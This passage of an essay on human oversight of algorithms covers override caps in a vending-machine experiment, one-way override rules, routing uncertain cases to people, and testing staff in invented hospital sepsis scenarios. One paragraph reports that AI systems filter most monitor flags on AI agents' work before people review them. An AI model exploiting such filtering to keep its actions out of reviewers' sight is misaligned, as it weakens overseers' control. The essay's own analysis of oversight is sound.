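An organisation can leave overrides to the user but limit their number. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this in a randomised field experiment at a large Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and 4,000 products. An AI system decided how much of each product to restock. The researchers assigned 553 workers to three groups. One group could not override the system, one could override it freely, and one could make at most two downward overrides per machine (stocking less of a product than the AI had prescribed).

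| Condition | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Baseline | Baseline |
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm |

The cap of two overrides kept about two-thirds of the reduction in stock without the loss of sales. Zhao and colleagues found that workers under the cap chose better products to override. With only two overrides, a worker has to decide which of her doubts are strongest instead of acting on all of them.

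For example, suppose a worker wants to cut six products, and her chances of being right are 90, 80, 60, 45, 40 and 30 per cent. Each correct cut gains one unit and each mistaken cut loses one. If she makes all six, she gains 0.9 units on average. If a cap limits her to two and she picks the best two, she gains 1.4, because the cap rules out three bad cuts as well as one worthwhile one. If she couldn't tell good cuts from bad and picked two at random, she would gain only 0.3, less than she would without the cap. The experiment therefore suggests that these workers had a fair idea of which overrides were their best, even though they made worse ones when there was no cap.

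The gains were largest for experienced workers and for products with high incentives or growing sales. Past sales are a poor guide to a growing product's future sales, so a person's judgment may well help there. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a similar result from a study of managers who could overrule a stocking model. When demand was volatile, the managers anticipated shifts better than the model did, so their changes improved stocking decisions.

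Experience helped the vending workers but not the bail judges. Feedback may explain the difference, since a worker who returns to a machine can see what has sold, while a judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a policy tailored to individual workers raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 per cent.

The cap may work much less well in a hospital. The vending worker can consider all the products in a machine before she uses her two overrides, but a nurse sees patients one at a time and doesn't know whether a later patient will need an override more. A blocked override could also leave a patient without antibiotics, while the retailer only ends up with a few extra drinks. A software fault would make more overrides justified, so the cap would do the most harm when staff most needed to intervene. A hospital that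 wanted some of the cap's benefit could let staff exceed the limit with a colleague's agreement. A hard limit would also fit badly with the EU AI Act, under which overseers should be able to reject an output in any particular situation.

Zalando, a large European online retailer, has tried a more selective limit. Its algorithms set most prices, and managers can override them. In *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe two experiments with over 700,000 products, one of which blocked overrides that were forecast to do badly on profit margins. With a filter like this, managers do not run out of overrides on a busy day. But the filter needs data on similar past overrides, and it might block a manager who, like Meehl's sociologist, knows about something that has never happened before.

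### Overrides in one direction

Some decisions are much safer to change in one direction than the other. Pozzi and colleagues mention the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England. A computerised safety system had stopped a train because another was on the track ahead, but staff overruled it and restarted the train, and five people were seriously injured. A one-way rule would let any employee stop the ride but require a further check before anyone overruled the computer to restart it.

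A one-way rule at the invented hospital might let staff treat patients whom the software rates as low-risk, but not withhold treatment from patients it flags as high-risk. Suppose staff make 100 overrides towards treatment, of which 30 are right, and 100 against it, of which 75 are right. A missed case does four units of harm, and a needless treatment does one. The overrides towards treatment prevent 120 units of harm and cause 70, for a net gain of 50. The overrides against treatment prevent 75 units and cause 100, for a net loss of 25. The hospital would do better to allow only overrides towards treatment, even though staff are right much less often when they make them.

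This would also block the 75 good overrides, including the one for the woman with asthma. Allowing overrides against treatment only if a physician agrees could preserve many of them. A ward full of patients with failing kidneys might need a different rule, because needless fluids do them more harm.

### Sending selected cases to people

Routing gives the AI the routine cases and sends the rest to people. Suppose a system is confident in 800 of 1,000 cases and right in 99 per cent of them, but right in only 70 per cent of the other 200. A person is right in 85 per cent of both groups. The AI alone would get 932 cases right. If the person decides the 200 uncertain cases, the total rises to 962.

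Nobody sees the eight errors among the 800 confident cases, and a person who looked at all 800 might not find them either. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people checked facts online with the help of AI predictions. They made less effort when the AI was confident, and they gave its predictions too little weight, partly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. Both findings support letting the AI decide the cases it is good at. But the organisation should still send people a small random sample of those cases without showing them the AI's answer. At the normal error rate, they would find an error in a sample of 40 less than half the time. If a fault raised the error rate to 20 per cent, they would find about eight errors in a sample of that size.

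An organisation can also divide a single case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They split each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had a language model rate them all. They then calculated which aspects were most worth asking a person about. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking about an aspect is:

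value = (how strongly the person's extra information predicts the outcome)² × (how much that information varies once the AI's rating is known)

If the AI rates every paper two points too high for clarity but ranks the papers as people do, the organisers can subtract two points without asking anyone. If it gives nearly every paper the same score for originality, a person's view is much more useful. Tan and colleagues predicted overall scores about as well with human ratings of the best three aspects as with all ten. Their predictions were substantially worse when they chose the aspects on which people and AI disagreed most. However, they extracted the human ratings from finished reviews, whose writers had presumably read the whole paper. A reviewer asked about only three aspects might miss what a full reading would reveal. For the sepsis software, the result suggests asking the nurse about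 the patient's skin and recent medicines, but not about the pulse.

Routing can leave people with very little to decide. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. AI systems filter and summarise the flags first. The reviewers may have full authority to object, but they can use it only on the records that get through the filter.

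To prevent this, an organisation can reserve some stages for people however capable the AI becomes. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* proposes this for research that sorts interviews and other texts into categories. People would supply the background knowledge, refine the definitions of the categories, and check the interpretations by discussing them. A hospital could likewise reserve for people the choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one. This takes extra time even where the AI would have chosen well, and it achieves nothing if people approve the AI's draft without reading it.

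### How to find out who should decide

A hospital can test these arrangements on its own wards. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies randomised trials by design. In a stepped-wedge trial, for example, wards adopt a new arrangement one after another in random order, so the hospital can compare wards that have changed with those still waiting. The trial should run for months, because staff may treat the software differently once they are used to it.

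Recorded reasons can show which overrides to trust. Suppose a hospital requires overrides against treatment to be right more than 80 per cent of the time. If nurses dismiss 600 warnings because of recent steroid use and are right in 500 of them, or 83 per cent, they could make that override alone. If they are right only 70 per cent of the time when they write "looks well", a physician should confirm those overrides. With 60 cases instead of 600, the margin of error on the 83 per cent would be about nine points, too wide to show whether the nurses meet the requirement. Staff may also learn which reason is accepted most easily and start to write it for every patient, so somebody has to check a sample of the reasons against the patients' charts.

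The hospital also has to find out whether the nurse or the software was right. If a nurse dismisses a warning, the patient's next few days will usually show whether she should have. If she accepts it and the patient recovers after taking antibiotics, nobody can tell whether the patient needed them. The hospital could run the same blood tests whenever the nurse and the software disagree, regardless of whose decision is followed. For patients so close to the threshold that either choice is acceptable, it could also choose at random which decision to follow, with the patients' consent.

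Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisation already knows the right answer. Airports use them to test security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A hospital could add wrong outputs to old cases in a training session, where they can't hurt anyone. It would have to include correct outputs too, or a nurse could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

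Even a good test of this kind gives little information about one person. A nurse who catches 12 of 20 planted errors might have a true rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. People also find errors more easily when errors are common, so she may do worse on the ward, where they are rarer. And because the test uses old cases on a screen, it can't measure how well she finds information that the software lacks, such as what a patient's daughter might tell her at the bedside.

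With enough data, a deployer could make override rights depend on a person's record, but it would need to compare staff on similar cases. The argument for using records is that Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. However, the percentage of a reviewer's overrides that are right can be a very unfair measure, because it falls where the system is better and leaves fewer errors for her to catch. With the same skill, she might be right in 75 per cent of her overrides on one ward and 39 per cent on another. A manager who looked only at that percentage would reward her on the first ward and take away her authority on the second.

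People will also try to protect their success rates. One proposal would show physicians an AI's diagnosis only when the AI's confidence exceeds their own success rate for that disease. Kempt and colleagues expect this to make physicians reluctant to suggest rare diseases. Override rights that depended on a success rate could have the same effect, since the safest way to keep them would be to overrule the system only in obvious cases.

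Someone who has lost the right to override can't earn it back by making good overrides, and a new nurse has no record. The hospital could let both log their disagreements without acting on them, and count those towards their records. It should also tell staff what it measures, let them challenge mistakes, and use the results for training before it restricts anyone. In the United States, the proposed ban on sharing override data about named staff could prevent much of this, although the hospital could still base override rights on the type of reason given.

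### Two arrangements at the invented hospital

Under the second-opinion rule, the nurse tells the physician on duty about the steroid tablets, and the physician agrees that the woman with asthma probably doesn't have sepsis. This contradicts the warning, so the physician must consult a colleague. At night that may mean phoning someone at home who has never seen the patient, although the physician can order blood tests in the meantime. If the colleague agrees, the team withholds antibiotics and watches her closely.

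Kempt and Nagel's rule, which they wrote for the physician in charge, does not help the man with mottled skin. The software rates his risk at 5 per cent. If the physician reads the chart and also thinks he can wait, the two agree and nobody calls a colleague, even though the nurse has seen a sign that raises the risk to 34 per cent. To help him, the hospital would have to let the nurse's objection trigger a second opinion too.

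The hospital could instead use a one-way rule with escalation. A standing order would let the nurse start treatment when the software has given no warning, but she would need the physician's agreement to withhold treatment after a warning. The man would get antibiotics at once. The woman would have to wait for the physician, but not for a second physician, and the nurse could explain about the tablets in a sentence.

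This arrangement would have failed Adam Hart's patient in Nevada, because starting the fluids was the dangerous step for her. A nurse in Hart's position would have needed the physician's agreement to withhold them, and the physician might have been busy elsewhere. The hospital should also let any member of staff delay the fluids for ten minutes while the physician comes. A delay that short usually does little harm to a patient who needs them.
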